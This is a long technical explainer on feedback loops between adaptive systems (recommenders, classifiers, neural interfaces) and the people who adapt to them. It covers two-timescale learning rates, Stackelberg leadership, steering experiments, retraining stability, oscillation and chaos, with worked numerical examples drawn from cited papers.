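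Sarkar and Aggarwal (2026), in *Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, explain the slower rates using a simplified model. Noise constantly pushes the fast learner to either side of λ(y). These deviations cancel out over time if the slow learner reacts in proportion to them, but they leave a bias if its reaction has a curve or a kink. The mean squared error then falls at the slower of two rates, 1/k and 1/k^(a(1+ρ)), where ρ is 1 for a smooth curve and 0 for a kink. With a = 0.6, a smooth curve still allows the full rate of 1/k. A kink reduces the rate to 1/k^0.6, so cutting the typical error to a tenth takes about 2,150 times as many rounds.

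Sarkar and Aggarwal prove that these rates cannot be improved in general without changing the algorithm. Their corrected version keeps a running estimate of the bias and subtracts it from each slow update, which restores the rate of 1/k. The correction requires observing the nonlinear term directly, and they acknowledge that λ(y) is unknown in most problems. For a recommender, the correction would require knowing what users would do once they had fully adapted to the current settings.

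### Systems that never stop learning

All these rates depend on step sizes that shrink toward zero. Operators of a deployed recommender have good reason to keep its step size constant, because new videos and users keep arriving, and a system that learned less from each click every month would fall behind. With constant steps, R stays at a finite value and the noise never disappears.

*Two-Timescale Linear Stochastic Approximation* (Kwon, Dotson and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this case for linear h and g and noise with memory. The learners keep fluctuating instead of converging to a point, and the distribution of their fluctuations settles into a fixed one whose center is slightly off target. For constant steps a and b, the slow learner's variance is proportional to its own step b, but its bias grows with both steps. Its mean squared error is therefore roughly b + a², ignoring constants.

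Suppose the users have a step size of 0.1, the system has a step size of 0.001, and the constants are all about 1. The variance contributes 0.001 to the squared error and the bias contributes 0.01. Making the system ten times slower would cut the variance to 0.0001 but leave the bias almost unchanged. Beyond a certain point, slowing the system hardly improves its accuracy, because the remaining error comes from the users' step size, which the designer doesn't control.

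Collecting more data doesn't remove the bias either. Suppose a user's behavior follows x(n+1) = 0.9 × x(n) + 0.1 × noise, where the noise has variance 1. The average of x is zero, but the average of x² is 0.053 and stays there however long the record is. A system that reacts to x² will be off by a corresponding amount forever. Madhusudanarao and Singh (2026), in *Stationary Bias and Extrapolation in Nonlinear Two-Timescale Stochastic Approximation*, give a formula for the bias in the nonlinear case:

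bias ≈ a × c₀ + b × c₁ + (b²/a) × c₂

The constants c₀, c₁ and c₂ depend on the update rules and the noise but not on the step sizes. Madhusudanarao and Singh also study a known remedy for the bias: run the procedure again with both steps halved, double the new average and subtract the old one. This cancels the largest part of the bias, although it can increase the random error enough to offset the gain. The remedy works for algorithms, but a company cannot make its users repeat their adaptation at half the speed.

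### Do people meet the conditions?

Researchers have mostly applied these theorems to algorithms. Chandak mentions a case closer to that of people adapting to AI, in which the players of a game adjust their actions quickly while a manager slowly adjusts the game's parameters. But the theorems depend on assumptions about how the players behave, and real users may not meet them.

Proving that the iterates stay bounded is hard in general, but for people the assumption is easy to accept, because nobody can watch more than 24 hours of video a day. A developer can bound the system's side by capping its settings, as in the version by Singh and colleagues.

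A unique fast equilibrium is much more doubtful. Many conventions for using a shared tool have more than one stable form, like keeping left or right in a corridor. Individual skills may also depend on history, as with the exoskeleton users who leveled off early at a smaller energy saving. More practice might have closed the gap, but a designer who treated their plateau as λ(y) would have underestimated what people could do with the same device. Google's measurements of attention to ads are more encouraging, because the average user approached a new level similarly after every change.

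Smooth dependence may hold for a population even if it fails for every individual in it. In the admissions game described by Hardt and colleagues, an applicant gives up once getting accepted takes more effort than it is worth, so a tiny change in the classifier can cause a large change in behavior. But if the effort required varies widely among applicants, a small rise in the threshold makes only a few of them give up, and the average response is smooth. This averaging doesn't help when a personal assistant adapts to one user.

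The theorems also assume that h and g never change, but a real product gains and loses users, and people change for reasons unrelated to it. If such a change is gradual, one can treat it as another slow variable, as Kuehn does with drifting parameters. A sudden change, such as the launch of a rival product, moves the users' resting point at once, and the reduced equation is wrong until users get close to the new one.

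## Who gains when the system, or the user, is the faster side?

In the spam filter example, the speed ratio changed the path the two sides took but not where they ended up, because each side reacted only to what the other was currently doing. The outcome can change if the slower side anticipates the faster side's reactions. The faster side has time to reach its best response between the slower side's moves, so the slower side can predict the reply to each action it might take. It can then choose the action that works out best for it given that reply, which makes it a Stackelberg leader.

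If the follower always has a single best response, a leader can do at least as well as at any Nash equilibrium, because it can commit to its Nash action and the follower will choose the matching one. But leading is not always better than following. When one child cuts a cake and another picks the first piece, the cutter leads but gets at most half. So who gains from a difference in speed depends on the game and on whether the slower side uses its position as leader.

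### An operator's choice of speed

In Zrnic and colleagues' model, users revise their behavior at a fixed rate, and the operator chooses whether to update the system less often than they do ("proactive") or more often ("reactive").

Pricing algorithms on ride-sharing platforms raise fares when the supply of drivers dips. Researchers have observed drivers logging off together, waiting for the surge and then logging back on. The drivers could act first because they could predict how the algorithm would respond.

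The faster side moves τ times in each epoch, the period between two moves of the slower side. Zrnic and colleagues assume that users are no-regret learners. Regret is the gap between users' average loss and the loss they would have had from the best single action in hindsight, and for a no-regret learner it shrinks to zero over time. Users may therefore experiment and make mistakes, as long as their average loss approaches that of the best single action.

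Even without knowing what users want, a proactive operator can reach the equilibrium in which it leads. It deploys a slightly altered model, waits for the epoch to end, records its loss on the data people produce after reacting, and moves the model in directions that lowered the loss. The proof assumes that this loss is a convex function of the model, meaning bowl-shaped with no local minimum above the lowest point, and that it changes at a limited rate as the model changes. The bound on the average excess loss shrinks slowly, in proportion to 1/T^(1/4) after T epochs, so cutting the bound to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many epochs. An operator with monthly epochs would need a faster method, such as estimating how users respond and calculating the best model from that estimate.

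Users don't have to finish reacting within each epoch. If they improve by gradient descent on a suitably curved loss and start each epoch where they left off, a fixed number of steps per epoch is enough to keep the same rate.

A reactive operator has an easier task, because it only has to refit the model until it matches users' current behavior. Both sides' average losses then approach their values at the equilibrium in which users lead, provided τ is very large and users' choices vary continuously with their experience. This theorem requires more of users, who have to compare the results of their actions over many epochs instead of learning what works against a fixed model.

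Being slow is not enough to lead. In the coin example, an operator that waits for people to react before retraining is as slow as a leader, but it does not reach the leader's choice because it fits each model to people's reactions to the previous one.

### When both sides prefer that users lead

Zrnic and colleagues found standard learning problems in which both the operator and users do better when users lead. Suppose a lender uses linear regression to predict repayment from several numbers on a form. Applicants can shift their numbers by a total distance of up to B standard deviations, which doesn't change how much they will repay. The true relationship between the numbers and repayment has a strength of 1.

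Against a fixed model, every extra bit of manipulation raises the prediction, so applicants use their whole budget. A lender who leads anticipates this and gives the numbers only 1/(1 + B²) of their true weight. If applicants lead, the lender refits the model after they have acted. A shift of s then raises the average prediction by s/(1 + s²), because the refitted model relies less on the numbers as manipulation grows. This gain is largest at s = 1, so applicants with a budget of 2 stop halfway:

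| With B = 2 | Lender leads | Applicants lead |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the shift | 2 | 1 |
| Applicants' gain in predicted repayment | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Lender's loss due to manipulation | 0.40 | 0.25 |

If B is 1 or less, applicants use their whole budget either way and the order makes no difference.

The numbers in this example depend on the lender's model having no constant term. With one, the model could subtract a shift common to all applicants, and manipulation would achieve nothing in either order.

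The result for logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions, is harder to dismiss because only people whose true label is negative manipulate their data, so subtracting a constant cannot correct for the manipulation. Zrnic and colleagues prove that both sides do at least as well when users lead, whatever the original data look like. In simulations of 50,000 epochs with 200 fast updates each, both sides did strictly better when users led if the budget was 2 and 10% or 50% of cases were positive. When 90% were positive, or when the budget was 1, long-run losses were the same whichever side led.

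A more serious limitation is that the model treats all users as one player. Applicants gain from restraint because the lender then gives their numbers more weight. But one applicant among thousands barely affects the lender's model, so each does better by manipulating to the limit, whatever the others do. The drivers had to coordinate for the same reason. The result therefore fits an organized group, or a system that adapts to one person, better than a crowd of strangers.

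Users may also be able to choose their own speed. If both sides want to lead, each has a reason to update more slowly than the other, and Zrnic and colleagues point out that this could prevent any interaction. This contest doesn't arise in the regression examples, because the operator would rather follow.

### People against fast and slow machines

Chasnov and colleagues tested the effect of speed on 20 people, using the game in which a person moves a mouse or finger to shrink a bar on a screen. The person chooses a number h, the machine chooses a hidden number m, and the height of the bar shows the person's cost. The two costs are neither aligned nor opposed:

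person's cost = h²/2 + 7m²/30 − hm/3 + 2h/15 − 22m/75 + 12/125

machine's cost = m²/2 + h² − hm

The machine's best response is m = h, and the person's is h = m/3 − 2/15. Both hold at h = m = −0.2, the Nash equilibrium. If the machine copies the person instantly, m always equals h, and the person's cost becomes 0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096. This is lowest at h = 0.2, the Stackelberg equilibrium with the person as leader.

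At each step, the machine closed a fraction α of the gap between m and h. Every participant played two 40-second trials at each of seven values of α: 0, 0.003, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. If the machine updated 60 times a second, the rate at which the experimenters recorded data, it would have needed about 13 seconds to close 90% of a gap at α = 0.003 and about a third of a second at α = 0.1.

People's typical actions moved from the Nash equilibrium when the machine adapted slowest to the Stackelberg equilibrium when it adapted fastest. The person's cost is 0.144 at the Nash equilibrium and 0.080 at the Stackelberg equilibrium, while the machine's is 0.020 at both. People therefore gained from the machine's speed, and the machine was no worse off as the follower.

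The slowest machine did not adapt at all, because the experimenters had fixed it at its Nash action. In *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence on machines that adapt slowly. They repeated the experiment with games in which one or both players controlled two numbers, and tested each version on 30 people. When both did, people's median actions were near the Nash equilibrium at α = 0.001, about halfway between the equilibria at 0.01, and near the Stackelberg equilibrium at 0.1. The machine's cost was lowest at the middle rate, because its ideal outcome happened to lie between the two equilibria. An operator might therefore prefer an intermediate speed to either extreme.

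Two plain gradient learners would not show this shift. Each would adjust its action based on how that action changes its own cost while the other's action stays fixed, so both would stop only at the Nash equilibrium. The location of that equilibrium, like the spam filter's final strictness, would not depend on their speeds.

People, however, moved the mouse and watched what happened to the bar. Suppose a person at the Nash equilibrium moves h from −0.2 to −0.1. If the machine's action stays fixed, the cost rises from 0.144 to 0.149, so the person moves back. If the machine responds immediately, the cost falls to 0.116, so the person keeps going. The person can discover this without knowing that the machine is adapting. Isa and colleagues reproduced the shift in simulation with an artificial player that tried two nearby actions, let the machine respond to each, and compared the resulting costs.

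In another experiment, a different group of 30 people saw a grid of 49 shaded dots around the cursor, each showing the cost of moving there if the machine's action stayed the same. This extra information moved their actions toward the Nash equilibrium, and at α = 0.01 it raised their costs. The display was misleading when the machine was about to respond. A fast system may therefore give users an opportunity to lead, but the interface can hide it.

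### Steering by changing the rule

A slow machine in these experiments reacted to the person's current action without anticipating the next one. The published cost functions imply that a machine that anticipated the person's response and led with a fixed action would choose m = −0.08, to which the person's best response is h = −0.16. The machine's cost would fall from its Nash value of 0.020 to 0.016, and the person's from 0.144 to 0.108. Both sides would therefore gain in this game, although Chasnov and colleagues did not test such a machine.

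They did test a more powerful kind of leadership, in which the machine commits to a rule for responding instead of a single action. Another 20 people played against the rule m = L × h, where the slope L set how strongly the machine responded to their movements. The machine followed this rule instantly within each 20-second trial and changed the slope between trials. It played one trial with slope L and the next with a slightly different slope, then compared its costs in the two trials and adjusted L in the direction that lowered them.

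The person's best response to a slope L is h = (22L − 10)/(35L² − 50L + 75). At the starting slope of 1, this gives 0.2, the outcome in which the person leads. At L = 5/11 it gives 0, the machine's ideal outcome. Over ten rounds of adjustment, people's typical actions moved from 0.2 toward 0, and by the end the machine's costs were statistically indistinguishable from its optimum. The machine did not need the person's cost function to achieve this. People still chose well given the rule they faced, but that rule determined which choice was best for them.

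The machine did less well with a method based on predicting people. A third group of 20 played against a machine that estimated how much their actions changed when its own did, then chose the best rule for that estimate. But the person's responsiveness depends on the machine's rule, so each new rule made the estimate out of date. In theory, this process leads to a point that is better for the person and worse for the machine. The slopes shifted significantly toward that point, but the change in people's actions was not statistically significant.

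The table gives the costs at each predicted outcome, calculated from the published functions.

| Machine's behavior | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, without anticipation (Nash equilibrium) | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Slow, leads with a fixed action (not tested) | 0.108 | 0.016 |
| Fast, so the person leads | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Revises its rule by predicting the person | 0.060 | 0.043 |
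| Revises its rule by comparing its own costs | 0.096 | 0 |

Steering therefore left people 20% worse off than in the game they led, though still better off than at the Nash equilibrium. It also worked from a different starting slope, with nine different targets for the machine, and with differently shaped cost functions. But all these games lasted minutes, involved one hand movement, and gave people a single visible goal. They show that steering is possible, but not how well it would work on someone with several goals.

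The steering machine responded to each movement at once but changed its rule only between trials, so the person led in choosing actions and the machine led in choosing rules. A recommender has the same structure if it responds to clicks within minutes while its operator revises the ranking formula every few months. Users can learn to influence what the feed shows them each day, but the operator can still choose the formula whose long-run effect on users suits the business.

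A slow system is easy for users to learn, and its predictability also lets an operator work out how users will react. Users may benefit from this, as they did when Google's study of their attention to ads led the company to show fewer.

An operator can also use the same power to find out what users want. Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025), in *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, aim for the outcome that is best for the person, even though the machine cannot observe the person's cost. They give the example of an exoskeleton that adapts to reduce the effort of walking. Isa (2026), in *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play*, describes such a procedure for a helper that sees only the person's actions:

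helper's new action = helper's last action + gain × direction × (person's new action − person's last action)

The helper keeps this rule fixed for an epoch while the person adapts, then starts again from the new position with a different direction. The person can always stay at the old position, which leaves the helper's action unchanged, so any move the person prefers to staying put is an improvement. Repeated epochs bring the pair to the person's optimum if the cost function is smooth, suitably curved, and responsive to the chosen directions. If behavior is noisy, the pair only gets close to the optimum. A high gain makes the noise worse, while a low one slows progress. Isa ran the procedure with 80 people, ten from each starting point.

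The helper and the steering machine both hold a rule fixed while people adapt to it. The steering machine then chooses the next rule to meet its own objective, while the helper chooses it to suit the person. Knowing that a system is slow is therefore not enough to tell whom it will benefit.

### How far ahead users must plan

If slow systems can steer users, a fast system should be safer for them, because it lets them lead. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) examines this possibility in a model where an algorithm maximizes engagement and responds optimally to users' strategies. Users lead by construction, so the paper focuses on how far ahead they must plan to get what they want.

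In one of Shirali's examples, a listener at work wants calm music but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Once one of those songs starts, she listens longer than she would to calm music, although she gets less out of it. A deliberate part of her mind decides whether to start listening, and an impulsive part determines how long she continues. The algorithm benefits from long sessions, so it will play the singer's songs unless the listener sometimes refuses.

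Suppose calm music is worth 10 to her each time and the singer is worth 8. Refusing the singer earns her nothing now but reveals what kind of listener she is, and the algorithm offers calm music from then on. If she values a reward one interaction later at γ times its present worth, refusing is worth 10γ/(1 − γ) in total and accepting is worth 8/(1 − γ). She should refuse only if γ is above 0.8. Shirali expresses this as a planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which must satisfy

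horizon > value of preferred item / (value of preferred item − value of tempting item)

The threshold is 10/(10 − 8), or 5 interactions. It would rise to 10 if the singer were worth 9, and to 100 if the singer were worth 9.9. A listener whose horizon is shorter than the threshold plays the singer every time. Although she leads the game, the outcome is the one the algorithm would have chosen, and her losses keep growing with the number of interactions.

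The threshold applies when listeners like her are too few to change what the algorithm offers by default. If there are enough of them, and all are prepared to refuse the singer, the algorithm offers calm music from the start and nobody has to give anything up to send the signal. As with the applicants and the drivers, people sacrifice less by leading when there are more of them.

Shirali finds that a small button for expressing disinterest can also lower the threshold, even if pressing it is a nuisance. The button lets the listener signal what she wants without giving up the singer altogether. Suppose pressing it lowers her utility by 1 and she listens to calm music for half as long as to the singer. She can then accept the singer just under half the time while pressing the button. This gives her about 0.5 × 8 − 1 = 3 in the interaction where she would otherwise get nothing, and the threshold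 falls from 5 interactions to 3.5.

These results come from a model, not from observations of listeners, and the model assumes that people know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm knows every group's strategy. But it shows that users may need patience to benefit from leading, which is easy to miss under the no-regret assumption. Zrnic and colleagues' users reach the equilibrium in which they lead because they judge their actions by average results over an unlimited number of epochs, whereas an impatient user may never make the initial sacrifice.

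The same arithmetic shows why the system's speed matters to such a user. Shirali's algorithm adapts correctly after a single refusal. If it needed five, the listener would have to give up five rewards first, and she should refuse only if γ⁵ is above 0.8. The threshold would rise from 5 interactions to about 23. The people shrinking a bar needed almost no foresight to lead a fast machine, because its response appeared on the screen in a fraction of a second. With a recommender that takes days to respond, they would have to keep refusing things they partly enjoy before they saw any benefit.

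## When does the loop oscillate, run away or become chaotic?

So far, both sides have usually settled. But two learners can also oscillate, or push each other further and further from any equilibrium. The outcome depends on how strongly each side reacts, as well as how fast.

### A system that reinforces itself

Suppose a recommender shows someone too many cooking videos. Let m be the excess over the amount at which neither side would change anything. The user watches some of what appears, so the recommender infers an interest in cooking and shows more. The user also corrects the feed by skipping cooking videos and searching for other things. Let h be this correction, which is negative when it pushes cooking down, and measure time in weeks:

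dm/dt = m + 2h

dh/dt = R × (−2m − h)

Without correction, the excess m would grow by a factor of about 2.7 a week. The correction h moves toward −2m at a speed set by R. If the user adjusts almost instantly, h stays close to −2m and the equation reduces to dm/dt = −3m, so the excess soon shrinks toward zero.

At lower values of R, the correction lags. The user keeps skipping cooking videos after the excess has gone, so the feed ends up with too few of them. The user then skips them less often, but again too late, and the excess returns.

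The coefficients of the two equations determine whether these swings grow. They form a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (−2R, −R). Its trace, the sum of the diagonal, is 1 − R, and its determinant is 3R. A system of two linear equations returns to rest if the trace is negative and the determinant is positive, so this loop is stable only when R is above 1. It oscillates when the square of the trace is less than four times the determinant, that is, when R is between about 0.07 and 13.9.

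| R | Length of one full swing | Size of each swing relative to the last | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | No swings | – | Runs away |
| 0.5 | 5.2 weeks | 3.7 | Swings grow |
| 1 | 3.6 weeks | 1 | Swings persist |
| 2 | 2.6 weeks | 0.27 | Swings die out |
| 20 | No swings | – | Returns to rest |

At R = 0.05, the user adjusts so slowly that the excess more than doubles every week in the long run.

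The threshold at R = 1 exists only because the excess reinforces itself. If the recommender instead drifted back toward a default mix, the first equation would begin with −m. The trace would then be −1 − R and the determinant 5R, so the loop would be stable at every speed ratio. At R = 1 it would still oscillate, but each cycle would be only about 4% as large as the last. The spam filter and the spammers in the earlier example also tended to return to rest on their own, which is why their speeds affected only the path they took.

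Stability also depends on the strength of the correction. If the first term were 3m, the user would have to adjust with R above 3 to stabilize the feed. If it were 4m or more, no speed of adjustment would stabilize it, because even the full correction subtracts only 4m.

Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, prove a general version of this threshold for zero-sum games, in which one side's loss is the other's gain. Each side follows its own gradient, and the ratio of their learning rates plays the part of R. The cooking equations describe such a game, in which the recommender tries to lower the following quantity and the user tries to raise it:

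−(m² + 4mh + h²)/2

If the user's correction stayed at zero, the recommender could lower this quantity by moving m away from 0 in either direction, so the resting point is not a Nash equilibrium. If the recommender instead accounted for a correction of −2m, the quantity would become 3m²/2, which is smallest at m = 0. The resting point is therefore a Stackelberg equilibrium with the recommender as leader, even though neither side anticipates anything.

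Fiez and Ratliff show that, borderline cases aside, a resting point is stable at every ratio above some finite threshold if and only if it is a Stackelberg equilibrium with the slow side as leader. The threshold is 1 in the cooking example and 2 in one of theirs. Nash equilibria are stable at every ratio, as is the version of the feed with −m. Earlier work had covered equal speeds and the limit of an infinite ratio, but real systems usually lie between the two.

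More separation can make the loop less stable. In another of the paper's examples, the two sides settle when they learn at the same speed, but not when the fast side learns more than twice as fast as the slow side. The fast side reinforces itself in one direction, so extra speed lets it run away before the slow side can restrain it. All these results apply only near a resting point, and the paper's experiments paired two neural networks, not a network and a person.

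### How strongly people may react to retraining

Many systems change in steps, when the operator retrains them. Each retraining may bring the model closer to the stable point, or overshoot it and leave the model farther away than before.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable point if

ε × β/γ < 1

Here ε is the most that the data can change per unit of change in the model. β and γ describe the loss, the measure of error that training minimizes. β is an upper limit on how fast the slope of the loss changes as the model or the data change, and γ is the minimum curvature of the loss as a function of the model. The best-fitting model therefore moves by at most β/γ per unit of change in the data. After one retraining, at most a fraction ε × β/γ of the distance to the stable point remains. In the coin example this fraction is 0.1, so each retraining removes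 nine tenths of the distance.

Perdomo and colleagues show that the condition can't be relaxed without further assumptions, because retraining can fail to converge whenever ε is at least γ/β. If the loss has no minimum curvature, retraining can fail to converge no matter how weakly people react. In one such case, the loss is a straight line, so the best model is always at one end of the permitted range, and retraining alternates between 1 and −1 forever.

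In practice, retraining often converges even when the condition fails. The same researchers simulated a bank scoring 18,357 people from a real credit dataset, where applicants could change three of their ten features. Only the weakest reaction they tested, ε = 0.01, met the condition. Brown and colleagues adapted this simulation and still saw convergence at ε = 25. With strong enough reactions, however, the bank's classifier diverged, and in a two-feature version it oscillated. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) notes that the original analysis does not cover such strong reactions, where ε × β/γ is far above 1.

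### Why waiting can make things worse

The condition assumes that people finish reacting before each retraining. If they react gradually, the timing of retraining can determine whether the loop is stable.

Suppose a navigation service forecasts traffic on a side road, and there is one level at which the forecast and the traffic would agree and stay put. When the forecast is 10 cars a minute above that level, drivers avoid the road, and traffic would eventually fall to 12 below it if the forecast stayed there. In general, traffic moves toward a target of −1.2 times the forecast, with both measured from that level. Drivers close half of the remaining gap to the target each day, and the service refits its forecast to the current traffic every k days.

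If the forecast and the traffic both start at 10, traffic on the next four days is −1, −6.5, −9.25 and −10.625. A service that refits after one day adopts a forecast of −1, which is far closer to zero than 10 was. One that waits four days adopts −10.625, which is further away. Each refit multiplies the error by

−1.2 + 2.2 × 0.5^k

| Days between refits | Multiplier | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.10 | Settles almost at once |
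| 2 | −0.65 | Swings shrink |
| 3 | −0.93 | Swings shrink slowly |
| 4 | −1.06 | Swings grow |
| Very many | −1.20 | Swings grow faster |

Infrequent full refits can therefore destabilize a loop that frequent ones keep stable. A slower system was safer in the cooking example, but these refits are infrequent rather than slow, because each one moves the forecast all the way to the latest traffic. If the service waited for drivers to finish reacting but then moved its forecast only a fraction s of the way to the new traffic, the multiplier would be 1 − 2.2s, and the loop would be stable for any s below about 0.91. At s = 0.5 the multiplier would be −0.1, the same as with full daily refits.

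People who respond late can steady the loop in a similar way. In one of Brown and colleagues' models, groups receive information at different rates. Suppose half the drivers in this model respond to the current forecast and half to the previous one, and each group's target is −1.2 times the forecast it knows. If the service refits every round, the error shrinks by about 23% a round on average. If it waits until both groups have caught up, each refit multiplies the error by −1.2, so the swings grow.

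Brown and colleagues prove that, for any number of groups, both schedules converge when reactions are weak enough to meet the original condition. In their simulations of credit scoring with three groups, retraining every round took less time than waiting for everyone to catch up. Waiting took fewer retrainings at the two weaker of their three settings, so it may still suit an operator for whom retraining is expensive.

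### Predictions that make themselves true

When drivers avoid a road because heavy traffic is forecast, the forecast turns out too high. Other predictions are self-fulfilling. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives the example of a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and displays those with high predictions more prominently, which leads people to watch them for longer.

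In his basic model, the average outcome is a fixed part, such as the quality of a video, plus b times the prediction. Each retraining multiplies the prediction's distance from the stable point by b. If b is −1.2, the predictions alternate between the two sides of that point, landing farther away each time. If b is 1.2, they move farther away in one direction.

Changing the schedule can stop the swings but not the steady escalation. Suppose the target in the traffic example were 1.2 times the forecast, perhaps because drivers treated a busy road as a sign of a good route. The multiplier would be 1.2 − 0.2 × 0.5^k, or 1 + 0.2s with partial refits after a full reaction. Both are always above 1. Smaller or less frequent updates would slow the escalation but not reverse it. Hardt shows that a training penalty on large predictions can make the loop stable in both cases, although it shifts the point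 where the predictions settle.

Reactions that build on earlier ones can push a loop over this limit. In an example by Brown and colleagues, the outcome in each round is

new outcome = 1 + ε × old outcome + ε × model

The best-fitting model equals the latest outcome. Suppose ε is 0.6. Retraining would converge to 2.5 without the term for the old outcome, but with that term each retraining moves the model 20% further than the one before. If the operator changed the model once and then left it alone, each round's outcome would still add to the next, so the outcome would eventually shift by 0.6/(1 − 0.6), or 1.5, times the change.

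For such reactions, Brown and colleagues prove convergence under a stricter condition:

ε × (1 + β/γ) < 1

Here ε also limits how much the old data can affect the new. For squared error, where β = γ, ε must be below 0.5, and the example shows that this limit can't be raised in general. But memory isn't always harmful. In the traffic example, half of each day's traffic carries over from the day before. Daily refits converge even though ε is 0.6, which violates the condition, because the old traffic offsets part of a reaction that would otherwise overshoot.

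### Cutoffs and models that settle before people do

All these conditions assume that a small change in the model causes only a small change in behavior. This assumption fails when an institution acts on a cutoff. Public schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite evidence from Wisconsin that the actual chance of graduating jumps at this cutoff.

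In an extreme version, students graduate if they get help and not otherwise, and the school helps them only if their predicted chance of graduating is 50% or less. If the prediction is 0%, the school helps them and they graduate. Retraining on this result gives a prediction of 100%, so the next students get no help and don't graduate. The prediction alternates between 0% and 100% forever, and no prediction is stable.

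Hospitals face a similar problem when they use predicted readmission risk to decide which patients get extra care. If the care works, a model retrained on the results may underestimate the risk for future patients who don't receive it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes this problem and lists oscillation as a separate risk, in which repeated retraining keeps changing the predicted class.

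If a school retrained on all past results, its predictions would settle, but its students' results would keep alternating. Starting from 0, the predictions would be 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, and so on, approaching 1/2. Each new result would have less weight than the last, so the system would adapt more and more slowly. But the predictions would still keep crossing the cutoff, so one group of students would get help and graduate, and the next would get none and fail.

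This limits what a general result by Farina and Perdomo can guarantee. They show that picking at random among the models produced by any no-regret learning algorithm gives a mixture that becomes stable over time, however people react, even if their behavior changes abruptly. "Stable" here means that no single model would have a lower average loss on the data the mixture generates. The operator then has no reason to retrain, but the mixture may still treat people very differently from one round to the next.

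Randomizing also avoids a computational problem. When reactions are smooth but strong, computer scientists know of no efficient general method for finding a single stable model.

### Corrections based on old information

A loop can also oscillate because the system is correcting an error that no longer exists. Let m be the error, c the rate at which the system corrects it, and T the age of the system's information:

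dm/dt = −c × m(t − T)

The error decays if there is no delay, but with a delay it returns to zero only if c × T is below π/2 (about 1.57). When c × T equals π/2, the error swings with constant amplitude. If m = cos(ωt), the left side of the equation is −ω × sin(ωt) and the right side is −c × cos(ωt − ωT). The two are equal when ωT = π/2 and ω = c, which gives c × T = π/2. Each full swing then lasts four times the delay.

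Suppose a shop's recommender learns about purchases three days late. If it corrects errors at a rate above about 0.52 a day, it will produce growing swings that each last around 12 days. Swings appear once the correction rate c multiplied by the delay T exceeds 1/e, or about 0.37, so the rate must be no more than about 0.12 a day to avoid oscillation altogether.

Updating the model every minute wouldn't raise these limits, because the information would still be three days old. It could make the loop less stable if it led to faster correction. A recommender that also responds to an immediate signal, such as clicks, is safer. If the immediate correction is stronger than the delayed one, the loop is stable however long the delay.

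### From alternation to chaos

In the linear examples, unstable swings grow forever. Real predictions and behavior have limits, so the swings eventually stop growing. They may then repeat in a regular cycle or become chaotic, meaning that they never repeat and that a tiny difference in the starting point eventually changes their whole course.

*Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies several companies that predict the same outcome and influence it, such as hedge funds that predict a price and move it by trading. Each company's model divides a total weight of 1 among several features of the data. The higher the weights, the more the companies push the outcome in the opposite direction. L is the sum of the companies' influences. After each round, each company shifts weight toward the features that would have reduced its error.

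In the simulated example, there are two features and the stable weight on the first is 0.7. If p is the current weight on that feature and η is the learning rate, then

new odds = old odds × e^(−20η(1 + L)(p − 0.7))

where the odds are p/(1 − p). The behavior depends on the product 20η(1 + L), which combines the size of the companies' steps with the strength of their influence.

Below about 9.5, the weight settles at 0.7 if it starts nearby. At 10, it alternates between roughly 0.57 and 0.83. At 15 (η = 0.05 and L = 14), Piliouras and Yu found chaos. From a starting weight of 0.2, the formula gives successive weights of 1.00, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98, 0.47, 0.96 and 0.34. The prediction error was just as erratic, and the chaos persisted when the companies estimated their gradients from noisy samples.

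More generally, they prove that for a given set of influences, small enough learning rates lead to convergence. But with two features that meet a condition on how they vary together, chaos becomes possible at any fixed learning rate once L is large enough. A learning rate that is safe for one company can therefore be too high for 20 companies, even if none of them changes its own behavior. It can also become too high for a single company as that company's influence grows.

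The theorem proves chaos only in the Li–Yorke sense, which requires an infinite set of starting points whose paths repeatedly come close together and separate again. That set may be so small that most starting points still lead to regular behavior. The proof also considers companies that all start with the same model and learn at the same rate. The simulations are better evidence that erratic behavior can occur from an ordinary starting point, though only in this simple market.

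### Do deployed systems oscillate?

None of these studies measured an oscillation between a deployed learning system and its users. The credit simulations combined real financial records with invented applicant reactions. Kehrenberg and colleagues' example of a traffic jam after a concert is hypothetical, including their estimate that traffic would settle within hours.

Researchers have observed ride-sharing drivers logging off together and returning when fares surge, so this case is closer to field evidence. The drivers cause the resulting swings in supply and prices on purpose, so the swings don't show that two learners can fall into a cycle that neither intends.

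The lack of measurements is weak evidence of how common such cycles are, because finding one would require data on how people reacted to a series of different models. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no such dataset and warn that collecting one could be very expensive or even unethical. The data would also cover only the models that the operator had deployed.

An operator may be able to estimate from its own records how strongly people react to its predictions. In the basic model used by Hardt, three successive versions of the predictor are enough. Suppose one retraining raises a prediction by 10 and the next lowers it by 8. The ratio of the two changes is −0.8, so the swings should shrink by a fifth each time. A ratio of −1.1 would mean that they were growing. This works even if retraining never converges, but it requires that the strength of people's reactions and the part of the outcome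 that doesn't depend on the prediction stay the same. If demand also changed with the season, the ratio would reflect that change as well as people's reactions.

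## What happens when an interface learns as fast as the person using it?

Researchers who study neural interfaces can record both the user and the interface many times a second, and can set how fast the interface learns. They can therefore test directly what happens when the two learn at similar speeds.

A neural interface picks up electrical signals through electrodes on the skin or in the brain. Its decoder uses them to move a cursor, for example, while the person watches the cursor and corrects it. Gillam (2026), in *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework*, gives examples such as wristbands for controlling devices with small finger movements and implants that let paralyzed patients operate computers. Researchers call the person's mapping from intentions to signals the encoder.

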